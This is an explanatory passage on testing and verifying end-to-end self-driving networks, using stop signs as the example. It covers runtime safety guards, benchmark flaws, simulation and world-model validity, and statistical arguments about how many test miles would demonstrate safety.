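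A map can give the position of a permanent sign much earlier. Waymo says its maps let the onboard computer concentrate on anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. But the checker has to rely on the car's sensors to detect that temporary sign.

A badly written rule could also interrupt a good stop. Suppose the network starts braking 45 metres from the line at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. When the car has slowed to 6 metres per second, it has 9 metres left. The rule requires exactly that distance, 3 metres for the half-second response time and 6 for braking. At any lower speed the rule requires more distance than the car has left, so the checker would brake harder even though the car was about to stop in the right place. The rule shouldn't allow for response time when the car is already braking. The checker has to test the whole proposed path, not just the current speed and position.

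The checker also has to record whether the car has stopped. Once the car has stood still for the required second, the checker must let the car cross, or it will hold the car at the line indefinitely.

### A guard around an unchanged network

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured how much such a checker can help. Without changing the weights of TransFuser v6, an end-to-end research network trained by imitation, they placed a guard between the network and the controls of a simulated car. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS. None of the rules covers stop signs, but the red-light rule could be adapted to cover them.

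At a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop in the remaining distance d, which is v_stop = √(2bd) for braking rate b. It then limits the pedal command, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, to at most (v_stop − v)/k, where v is the car's current speed and k is a scaling constant. For example, if the line is 20 metres away, the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, b is 3 and k is 5, then v_stop is about 11 metres per second and the limit is about −0.49. If the network outputs light throttle at 0.2, the guard replaces it with −0.49, the closest command the rule allows, and does not change the steering. If the network is already braking at −0.6, the guard changes nothing.

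The researchers used Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts like those in training and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The benchmark's protocol runs each route three times. On the unfamiliar routes, the results were:

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
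| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Clean completions rose by a relative 15 percent. Collisions with pedestrians fell the most, by "up to 53%" according to the paper. That is a fall from about 19 collisions to 9 over 300 runs, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The driving score hardly changed because it falls when a car gets stuck as well as when it crashes, and the guard replaced some crashes with delays. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On familiar routes, the guard reduced clean completions from 93.3 to 92.3 percent and the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7.

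The researchers ran only the guarded version themselves and took the results without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so some of the smaller differences may come from the set-up or from chance. The fall in layout collisions, from about 45 runs to 23, is harder to explain that way.

#### What the guard takes from the network

The guard gets most of its information from the network it is supposed to check. The detected objects, an overhead map of the scene and the planned path all come from the same calculation that produces the driving command. If the network misses a red light in all its outputs, the guard can't apply its red-light rule. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's corrections are safe only if perception detects the hazard correctly. They did not measure perception quality, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining collisions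 happened because the network and the guard missed the same hazard.

Radar gives the guard some independence. In one test, the network treated a painted wall as open road, but the guard braked because the radar detected a solid object. Radar can't help in the same way with a stop sign, because it may detect the metal plate but not the instruction printed on it.

### What companies run beside their learned drivers

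Waymo's onboard validation layer appears to share information with the driver, although Waymo describes the layer as independent. According to Waymo's December 2025 post, the model that generates the car's paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". It also outputs the objects and road features that Waymo says make safety checks possible while the car drives. If the model misses a stop sign, the layer may miss it too, unless it gets the sign from a map or another source. The layer also uses techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so an assessor can't verify it just by reading a short list of rules.

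NVIDIA describes more separation between the learned driver and its checker. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, its classical safety stack is supposed to provide redundancy in sensing as well as in planning and execution. NVIDIA's Halos software adds "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking and its own model of the surroundings. How well this protects against the learned and classical stacks missing the same hazard depends on whether they share cameras or trained perception networks.

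Mobileye's design uses three systems. A Primary system proposes a path, and a Guardian checks whether it is valid. If the Guardian rejects the path, the car uses the output of the third system, the Fallback. A simpler design might take a majority vote among three systems. That works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but Mobileye points out that the systems might propose turning left, turning right and going straight, leaving no majority.

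Mobileye states in its slides that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is of order ε², because at least two systems have to fail. Either the Guardian accepts a bad path, or the car switches to a Fallback that is also wrong. There are three pairs of systems that could fail together, so the combined rate is at most 3ε². If each system misses one stop sign in 1,000, the combination misses at most three in a million.

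The three systems may not fail independently, just as a camera and a map may not. If one sign in 5,000 is so faded that all three systems miss it, the combination misses at least 200 signs in a million. Different software does not solve this if all three systems depend on detecting the same paint.

### The disagreement between Waymo and Wayve

Waymo told Reuters, in the July 2026 story carried by TimesLIVE, that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". In the same story, Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, said preset safety logic "becomes brittle" in unusual situations. He argued that human drivers stay safe in such situations by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

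Each company's position suits its business. Axios points out that Waymo's preferred safety standards would reward its long head start in testing. Wayve wants to expand quickly without mapping every road or writing code for local conditions.

The guard experiment is evidence against the broad version of Wayve's claim. The written rules helped most on unfamiliar routes, where one would expect brittle rules to do worst. This is probably because the useful rules were about physics. A car needs the same distance to stop whether the object ahead is a cow or a sofa. Wayve's criticism applies better to rules about social conventions, such as the stop-sign rule, because programmers won't think of every exception.

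An unnecessary intervention can also cause a crash. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give an example requirement that an emergency braking system brake needlessly at high speed at most once in 10,000 hours. A checker that tests ten paths a second makes 360 million decisions in that time. Making the checker less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous paths through.

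The harder the checker brakes, the more room the car behind needs. Suppose the following car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the checker brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the following car needs a gap of about 27 metres, roughly what the two-second rule for human drivers provides. If the checker brakes at 3, a gap of 8.4 metres is enough. The basic RSS model makes the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, so a car could brake for no reason, cause a collision and still have followed the model's rule.

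Stopping can also leave the car in a dangerous place. In one of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' examples, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard found no acceptable command, so it stopped the car, and the simulator recorded a timeout. On a real road, another vehicle might have been coming. The guard had no way to find a better path. A car would benefit from a fallback that can drive it to a safe place, much as the second controller in a Boeing 777 can keep flying the aircraft.

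Waymo is right that a learned network alone can't guarantee safety, since nobody can prove that it will recognise every stop sign. But a checker with wrong information can't guarantee safety either, and Waymo doesn't say in either of its posts how often its checker misses a dangerous path. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either approach safer than the other.

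For stop signs, the most useful figure would be the share of the network's missed signs that the checker also misses. If the network misses one sign in 10,000, a developer would need about a million approaches to stop signs to collect 100 misses, so it makes sense to create difficult approaches instead of waiting for them on the road.

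## Testing in chosen scenarios and in simulation

A tester can create difficult approaches to stop signs on a closed track or, far more cheaply, in a simulator, where a car that fails to stop injures nobody. The results are useful only if the tester picks revealing scenarios and the simulator behaves enough like a real road. The tester must first decide whether the network will actually control the car during the test.

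### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the network receives sensor data recorded during a human drive and plans a path at each moment, but the car never follows it. The error is usually measured as the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the network's path, so its next camera images depend on how it has just moved.

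The open-loop distance is a poor measure of a stop. Suppose the human driver stopped at the line for one second, and the network would have rolled across it at 0.8 metres per second during that second but otherwise driven the same way. Their positions would never differ by more than 0.8 metres, although only the human made a legal stop.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the path errors of seven networks with their driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.7 for running a red light. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 metres, and the highest score, 65.9. If smaller errors always meant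 better driving, the rank correlation between error and score would be −1. The paper reports −0.36, though the numbers it lists give about −0.14. With seven networks, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a four-second path causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Across eight networks, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score. The progress part alone had a correlation of 0.83 and the collision part only 0.45, so much of the agreement may reflect how readily the networks keep moving, which doesn't show whether they will stop at a stop sign. SafeDrive, the network with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for slow driving, but they also say the protocol behind these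 scores counts slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear.

Closed-loop scores can mislead too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the network's planned path, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. With this behaviour switched off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of another network, VAD, barely changed. The paper also tested a dummy driver that used no sensors, held 5 metres per second and steered along the route. It scored 48.6, even though it would drive through any stop sign. The benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, so networks that got stuck scored well on it.

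A high score doesn't guarantee good driving in other scenarios either. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) introduced 100 new scenarios with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians, and kept Bench2Drive's scoring. The score of LEAD, a version of the TransFuser v6 network from the guard experiment, fell from 94.7 on the original benchmark to 40.0. The score of SimLingo, which includes a small language model, fell from 85.1 to 41.0. The new scenarios took place in simulated towns where the networks had trained, so unfamiliar roads don't explain the fall. Bench2Drive also tests networks in towns where they have trained, which *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compares to a robotaxi service confined to a fixed area.

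### The size of a stop-sign scenario

Testers describe a scenario by its parameters, the quantities they can vary. A simple approach to a stop sign might have eight:

| Parameter | Possible range |
|---|---|
| Approach speed | 5 to 20 metres per second |
| Share of the sign hidden by a branch | 0 to 90 percent |
| Condition of the sign | new to badly faded |
| Light | midday sun to unlit night |
| Rain | none to heavy |
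| Distance to the car ahead | 5 to 100 metres |
| Distance of the nearest cross traffic | 0 to 150 metres |
| Speed of the cross traffic | 5 to 25 metres per second |

With ten values for each of eight parameters, there are 10⁸ combinations. At one minute per run, a single computer would take about 190 years to test them all, and a thousand computers would take about 69 days. CARLA can also produce different sensor data from the same situation, so testers may need to repeat every run. With five repeats, a thousand computers would need almost a year to test one version of the network at one junction.

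Even the full grid would miss failures between its values, such as the steering fault that Ghalan and colleagues found at an intermediate level of low sun. A smaller plan covers every pair of values, such as "badly faded" with "unlit night", at least once. This takes at least 100 runs and probably a few hundred at most, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

### Testing at the point of decision

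Testers can also save runs by calculating where the correct decision changes. Suppose the car has stopped at the line, the junction is 20 metres across, and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring the car's length, it takes √(2 × 20/2), or about 4.5 seconds, to cross. Traffic approaching at 13.4 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. The car should wait unless the gap is larger than that, so a tester learns most from gaps close to 60 metres. The car also needs room to stop before any queue beyond the junction. It leaves the junction at about 8.9 metres per second, so if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 8 metres of free road.

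Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed this idea into a method they later called critical configuration testing, or CCTest. They calculate each test from the vehicle's braking and acceleration so that a safe response always exists, which makes any crash the fault of the driving software.

Other tests often lack that check. In one of Sahu and colleagues' scenarios, a child runs into the road on a stormy night. The child appeared on SimLingo's camera 0.65 seconds before the car hit her at 35.9 kilometres per hour. At that speed the car travels about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, and it needs 6.2 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, an optimistic rate for a wet road. SimLingo should perhaps have been driving more slowly, but once the child appeared it had almost no chance of stopping in time. LEAD's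 failure is much clearer, because it had 1.2 seconds and hit the child at 20.7 kilometres per hour, a speed from which it could have stopped in about 2 metres.

The method saves runs only if a driver that handles the hardest case also handles easier ones. That assumption is reasonable for a written rule such as "go if the gap exceeds 60 metres", which gives the same answer for every larger gap, but a learned network has no such threshold in its code.

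### Four end-to-end autopilots under two tests

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, tested that assumption on the research networks InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. They used CARLA to simulate merging, changing lane, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at a traffic light. In the first three situations, they varied the distance of an approaching car and the free road ahead around the critical values, and ran each test five times. The network under test also drove the approaching car, so a crash couldn't be blamed on different software.

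All four networks had accidents or other safety failures, and each failed at least one test after passing a harder one. In one merging test, InterFuser was safe in all five runs with 40 metres of free road ahead. With 240 metres, which should be easier, the car behind ran into it in one run in five. Another merging test produced four different outcomes in five runs under identical conditions. Testing an end-to-end network only at the critical values is therefore not enough.

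Li and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of tests on four modular autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. Their overall failure rates were comparable to those of the end-to-end networks, and both kinds of system often broke the rules at yield signs. But three of the four modular systems could wait safely there in at least some tests, while none of the end-to-end networks could. LMDrive sometimes turned right when its route went straight on, and drove onto the pavement. Apollo was the only modular system that failed easier tests after passing harder ones.

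These are small research networks with top speeds between 4 and 6.5 metres per second, so their failure rates are weak evidence about commercial cars. Commercial cars are more likely to share the inconsistency than the failure rates, because nothing in imitation learning forces a network to treat a larger gap as safer.

#### Why the two tests disagreed

Li and colleagues also ran the four networks on the CARLA Leaderboard, version 1.0, which uses long routes with random traffic and staged hazards. InterFuser came first and Transfuser second on all four sets of routes, but Transfuser caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

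This is partly because the Leaderboard penalizes networks for accidents they didn't cause. The simulator's background cars caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, but these reduced a network's score as much as accidents it had caused itself. Some staged hazards were also hard or impossible to avoid, such as a pedestrian who walks into the side of the car.

The two methods also find different faults. Random traffic rarely arrives at the most awkward distance, so the Leaderboard recorded no merging accidents for three of the networks, while CCTest found them for all four. But CCTest missed a much simpler fault, which the Leaderboard had detected on ordinary routes. InterFuser and MILE both drove through a steady red light when Li and colleagues showed them one. CCTest's traffic-light tests had not revealed this because they began as the light turned from green to yellow, and both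 networks usually crossed in time. An assessor therefore needs easy tests as well as critical ones.

#### Results on stop signs

CCTest includes no stop signs, but the Leaderboard counts violations of them. On Town05 Long, a set of ten routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre and MILE 0.73. InterFuser and LMDrive ran none. LMDrive's result is weak evidence because, judging by its scores, it completed only about 30 percent of the distance.

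Each stop sign violation multiplies the score by 0.8. Transfuser's rate works out to about 2.3 violations on a typical route, which reduces the score by about 40 percent, yet Transfuser still came second. A tester who looks only at the total score could easily miss that a network regularly runs stop signs.

More recent results are less specific about stop signs. Bench2Drive's maps mark the area in which each stop sign applies, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), so researchers could publish a separate violation rate for stop signs. *CLEAR* (July 2026) listed success rates of 46 to 56 percent for three older networks on the benchmark's traffic-sign tests, but these figures don't isolate stop signs. Sahu and colleagues found that in clear daylight, LEAD ran a red light on 3 of 34 routes and SimLingo on 4 of 34. The counts are small,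 but both networks had most of their violations in clear daylight, when the light was easiest to see.

### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. The tester might start with 100 random scenarios, keep the ten in which the car came closest to failing, change each slightly, and repeat. If the car brakes late when a branch covers 40 percent of the sign, the search might try 50 percent, or the same branch at dusk.

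The search needs a measure of how close the car came to failing. The braking rate the car needed to stop at the sign is a better measure than the robustness score from temporal logic. That score gives little guidance when the car passes the test, because every full stop scores close to the maximum, however late the car began to brake. A car that had to brake at 6 metres per second squared came much closer to running the stop sign than one that needed only 2.

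A good search can find dozens of failures quickly, but it can't give the failure rate because it is designed to focus on the worst conditions. Fifty failures at night behind a wet branch may matter less than one at an ordinary junction, because cars encounter ordinary junctions far more often.

### From failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for the choice of difficult scenarios. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real driving and q(x) its probability in the test. If fᵢ is 1 when the car fails run i and 0 when it passes, the estimated failure rate over n runs is

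(1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the tester makes a scenario 500 times more common than it is on the road, each failure in that scenario counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is correct on average if the test includes every kind of scenario in which the car can fail.

Suppose a branch hides most of the sign on one approach in 1,000. The tester runs 500 approaches with a hidden sign and 500 with a clear one. The car fails 50 times, always with a hidden sign. Each failure is weighted by the share of approaches with a hidden sign on the road divided by their share in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one failure in 10,000 approaches. If the tester had sampled approaches as they occur on the road, they would have needed about 500,000 runs to see 50 failures.

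This method needs fewer runs only if the car never fails when the sign is clear. One such failure would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.0021. Even after 500 runs with a clear sign and no failures, the true failure rate on such approaches could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, sixty times the overall estimate. The tester therefore needs many ordinary runs as well, or another reason to believe that the car handles ordinary signs. The estimate also depends on p being accurate. If signs are hidden on one approach in 200, the true rate is five times higher.

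In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this principle to traffic. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous manoeuvre when it was most likely to expose a weakness. To make training practical, they removed the long stretches of driving in which nothing dangerous could happen. They tested a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and reported that their method estimated its safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

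That speed-up applies to crashes provoked by other vehicles' manoeuvres, not to those caused by a faded sign. The result is also unbiased only relative to the researchers' model of normal human driving. Yan, Zou and colleagues, from the same group, worked on that weakness in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to match real-world rates of crashes and near misses, along with ordinary speeds and distances.

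### Checking the simulator against the road

All these methods assume that a car that stops in the simulator would also stop on the road. The most direct check is a set of matched runs. Engineers drive a car up to a real stop sign, rebuild the junction in the simulator, and run the same software from the same starting position and speed. They then compare where the car began to brake, its lowest speed and where it stopped.

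A simulator can reproduce most of a car's behavior and still miss most of its failures. Suppose engineers run the same 200 approaches to a stop sign on the road and in simulation. The real and simulated cars both stop on the same 190. The real car runs the sign on the other ten, but the simulated car does so on only four of those. The results agree 97 percent of the time, yet the simulator misses six of the ten failures. Matched runs therefore need to include many real failures, which are hard to collect if the car rarely fails.

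Simulated images also have to affect the network as real ones do, and looking real to a person doesn't guarantee this. Engineers can test it by giving the network a real frame and its simulated copy and comparing the planned paths. If the network brakes earlier for a simulated sign than for the real one, the simulator makes the sign too easy to see. CARLA draws its scenes with a game engine. AlpaSim, described in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), uses neural networks to render more realistic sensor data. Other simulators rebuild a recorded street so that the car can see it from positions off the original path. The further the car strays from that path, the more of the image the simulator has to fill in.

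The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. In NAVSIM, they follow their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car pulls out from a stop sign in front of another car, that car won't brake, and the test may record a crash that a human driver would have prevented. In a simulator where other drivers always brake in time, a car that misjudges gaps will look safe. Engineers can compare how often real and simulated drivers brake for a car that pulls out at a given distance, but they have few recordings of the shortest gaps.

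The software that connects the network to the simulator also needs checking. Bench2Drive gave UniAD and VAD a navigation point roughly ten times further ahead than the one in their training data. After disabling the steering override, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the distance without changing either network, and UniAD's score rose from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

### Simulators that generate video

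Some developers now use a generative network, often called a world model, as the simulator. It receives the recent images and the car's next action and produces the images the cameras would record next. The driving network responds to those images with another action, and the cycle repeats.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues at Wayve, 2025) describes such a model. It starts with random noise in a compressed form of the video and removes the noise step by step until a scene remains. Engineers can specify the car's motion, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout, and the model generates matching views for several cameras at once. Wayve trained it on recordings of driving in Britain, the United States and Germany. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model built on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces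 lidar data as well as camera images, and engineers can change a scene by describing it in words.

Either approach could produce thousands of stop signs with different branches, dirt and lighting, without an artist having to build each one. But the simulator may fail on the same rare cases as the driving network. If both learned from recordings that contain hardly any signs half covered by snow, the driving network may fail to recognise such a sign, while the simulator may leave it out or draw it too clearly. The car would then pass because the test didn't include the hazard. *GAIA-2* can also take information from inside Wayve's driving network, which helps to recreate a particular scene. If the driving network had missed a temporary sign, the recreated scene might lack it too.

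Waymo replies that Genie 3 learned from far more, and more varied, video than any fleet could record. The company can therefore simulate events that its cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This makes an identical blind spot less likely, but it doesn't show that the generated scenes are accurate, and few people could tell whether a simulated lidar reading of an elephant is correct. Guan and colleagues warn that a world model can look plausible while getting rare interactions or the effects of the car's own actions wrong.

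Engineers can check for shared blind spots more directly by keeping some real recordings, especially of unusual signs and past failures, out of both networks' training and testing whether the simulator reproduces them. They can also run a separately trained sign detector on the generated video to confirm that the requested sign appears and doesn't vanish as the car approaches. A detector trained on the same recordings could make the same mistake, so people also need to inspect a sample of the video.

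Using the same simulator for training and testing adds another problem, because reinforcement learning rewards behavior that exploits the simulator's errors, and a test with the same errors can miss it. Testing in a simulator built differently can expose some of this behavior.

A track test avoids the simulator's errors. Engineers can put up a real stop sign, cover half of it with snow or a branch, and have the car drive towards it. They can run perhaps a few hundred approaches, so they should include scenarios the simulated car passed easily as well as those it failed. If the real car runs a sign that the simulated car stopped for every time, they have found a fault in the simulator as well as in the car.

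## How safe is safe enough, and how many miles would show it

Suppose tests on tracks, in simulators and on the road all show that a car runs one stop sign in 10,000. An assessor still needs a standard to decide whether that is safe enough. Three standards are common, and a car can meet one and fail another.

### Three standards

The car industry's safety standards, including ISO 26262, use the first test of whether a car is safe enough, the *absence of unreasonable risk*. A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances, so this test sets no numerical limit. The second test is whether the car causes *less harm than human drivers overall*, measured in crashes, injuries or deaths per mile. The third, which Britain has adopted in law, is whether the car drives at least as well as a *careful and competent driver*. This test concerns how the car behaves, whether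 or not anyone gets hurt.

A hypothetical car crashes 1.3 times per million miles on city streets where human drivers crash about 4 times. It passes two stop signs per mile and drives straight through one in 10,000 of them, in daylight, with nothing hiding the sign. That makes 200 violations per million miles. If one violation in 1,000 ends in a collision, these violations account for 0.2 of the 1.3 crashes.

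This car is much safer than human drivers overall, but it fails the third standard, because a careful driver would have seen those signs and stopped. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on why the fault is still there. If the developer could remove the fault by checking a map, most people would probably call the risk unreasonable. They might accept the risk if every known fix made the car brake for signs that don't exist and caused more crashes than it prevented.

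The case for judging by total harm is that keeping this car off the road would leave people exposed to three times as many crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of American state highway safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human drivers' safety record.

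One objection is that the people hit at the stop signs are mostly not the people the car saves elsewhere, and they were entitled to expect it to stop. Another is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it is a modest achievement. A fault in the network is also present in every car that runs it, whereas one driver's lapse affects only one car.

The public doesn't seem to judge by averages either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In the other, a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Lower total harm is a good reason to allow a car on the road, but developers should still fix the faults they can.

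Only the second standard can be tested by counting miles. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

### What a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that the car fails at any one stop sign. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can work out how large p would have to be to make such a clean record unlikely. With 5 percent as the limit,

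(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. (The 12/m that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua used for the camera and the map is a looser bound of the same kind.)

To show that a car runs fewer than one stop sign in 100,000, a tester needs three times that many encounters, or 300,000, without a failure. If the car fails once, the multiple rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the tester would need about 470,000 encounters in total.

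Testing a claim about a particular kind of sign requires passing many more signs. If branches or parked vans partly hide 1 percent of signs, the car has to pass about 30 million signs to encounter 300,000 partly hidden ones. If each of Tesla's cars passed one sign a day, together they would pass 30 million in 23 days, but someone would still have to find the partly hidden ones in the recordings.

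The weak assumption here is that encounters are independent. A robotaxi fleet that passes the same 2,000 signs once a day reaches 300,000 encounters in 150 days. If failure depends mainly on a sign's location and surroundings, those encounters amount to only 2,000 independent tests. For signs in the next city, the bound is then 3/2,000, or one failure in 667.

### Counting deaths

Deaths are much rarer than missed signs. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the formula behind the rule of three to calculate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

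That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To show that a car is better than human drivers, let H be the human death rate and λ the car's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

The first number in the bracket limits to 5 percent the chance of declaring a car safer than human drivers when it isn't. The second gives an 80 percent chance of recognising a car that is safer. If the car's death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, n is about 11 billion miles. If it is 5 percent below, n is 215 billion miles.

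Improvements in less serious events take far fewer miles to detect. By the same method, detecting a 20 percent improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

A large reduction in deaths would also be much easier to detect than a small one. Suppose the car cuts deaths by 80 percent. Over 580 million miles, we would expect about 6.3 deaths with human drivers and about 1.3 with the car. If the car were only as safe as human drivers, it would have a 5 percent chance of causing two deaths or fewer. With the 80 percent reduction, that chance is 87 percent, so 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that the car is safer.

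The human rate is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly through better vehicles. They expected it might keep falling, but it hasn't. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.34, the paper's figure for 2022, the minimum drops from 275 million miles to about 224 million.

A stricter safety standard raises the minimum number of test miles. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes while leaving the miles unchanged would lower the 2013 benchmark to roughly 0.64 fatalities per 100 million miles and raise the minimum to about 466 million miles. This is only a crude estimate of how sober people drive, since alcohol doesn't cause every crash in which it is a factor.

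The miles must also be driven in the right conditions, since a million dry miles in Phoenix can't show how a car handles snow. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member calculated from the RAND figures that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that they match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

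### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty with a much lower target failure rate. For the most critical aircraft systems, they commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years on one test rig.

Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular way around it, having separate teams write versions of the same program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. We can't assume that the versions fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system directly. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure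 rates of a car's camera and map, or of a network and its checker.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

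t/(t + s)

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death would have only an even chance of driving the next 100 million without one, and the same holds for any distance. Unless assessors have other evidence, they therefore need a test much longer than the distance over which they want to be confident that no one will die.

The target for cars is less strict. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, or about 270 times the aircraft target. Thousands of cars can also collect evidence at once. The 1993 argument still applies before release, when no such fleet exists, and after release to rare kinds of failure.

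### Adding what engineers already know

Assessors usually know something about a vehicle's safety before road testing starts. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, but point out that earlier calculations ignored this prior knowledge. Bayesian methods can use it, but they normally need a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and an optimistic prior can make a vehicle look safe even without supporting test evidence.

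Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. The assessor states one or two limited beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable prior that is consistent with them. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the car's failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants to know whether it is below some larger value p. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p after n trials without a failure is then

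θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For stop signs, let p be one in 100,000 and ε one in a million. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident that the car's failure rate is no higher than ε needs about 83,000 encounters without a failure to become 95 percent confident that it is no higher than p. An assessor who starts only 50 percent confident needs about 327,000, slightly more than the rule of three requires, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the testing needed. If p is the 2013 death rate, ε is a tenth of that, and the assessor starts 90 percent confident, the car must drive about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

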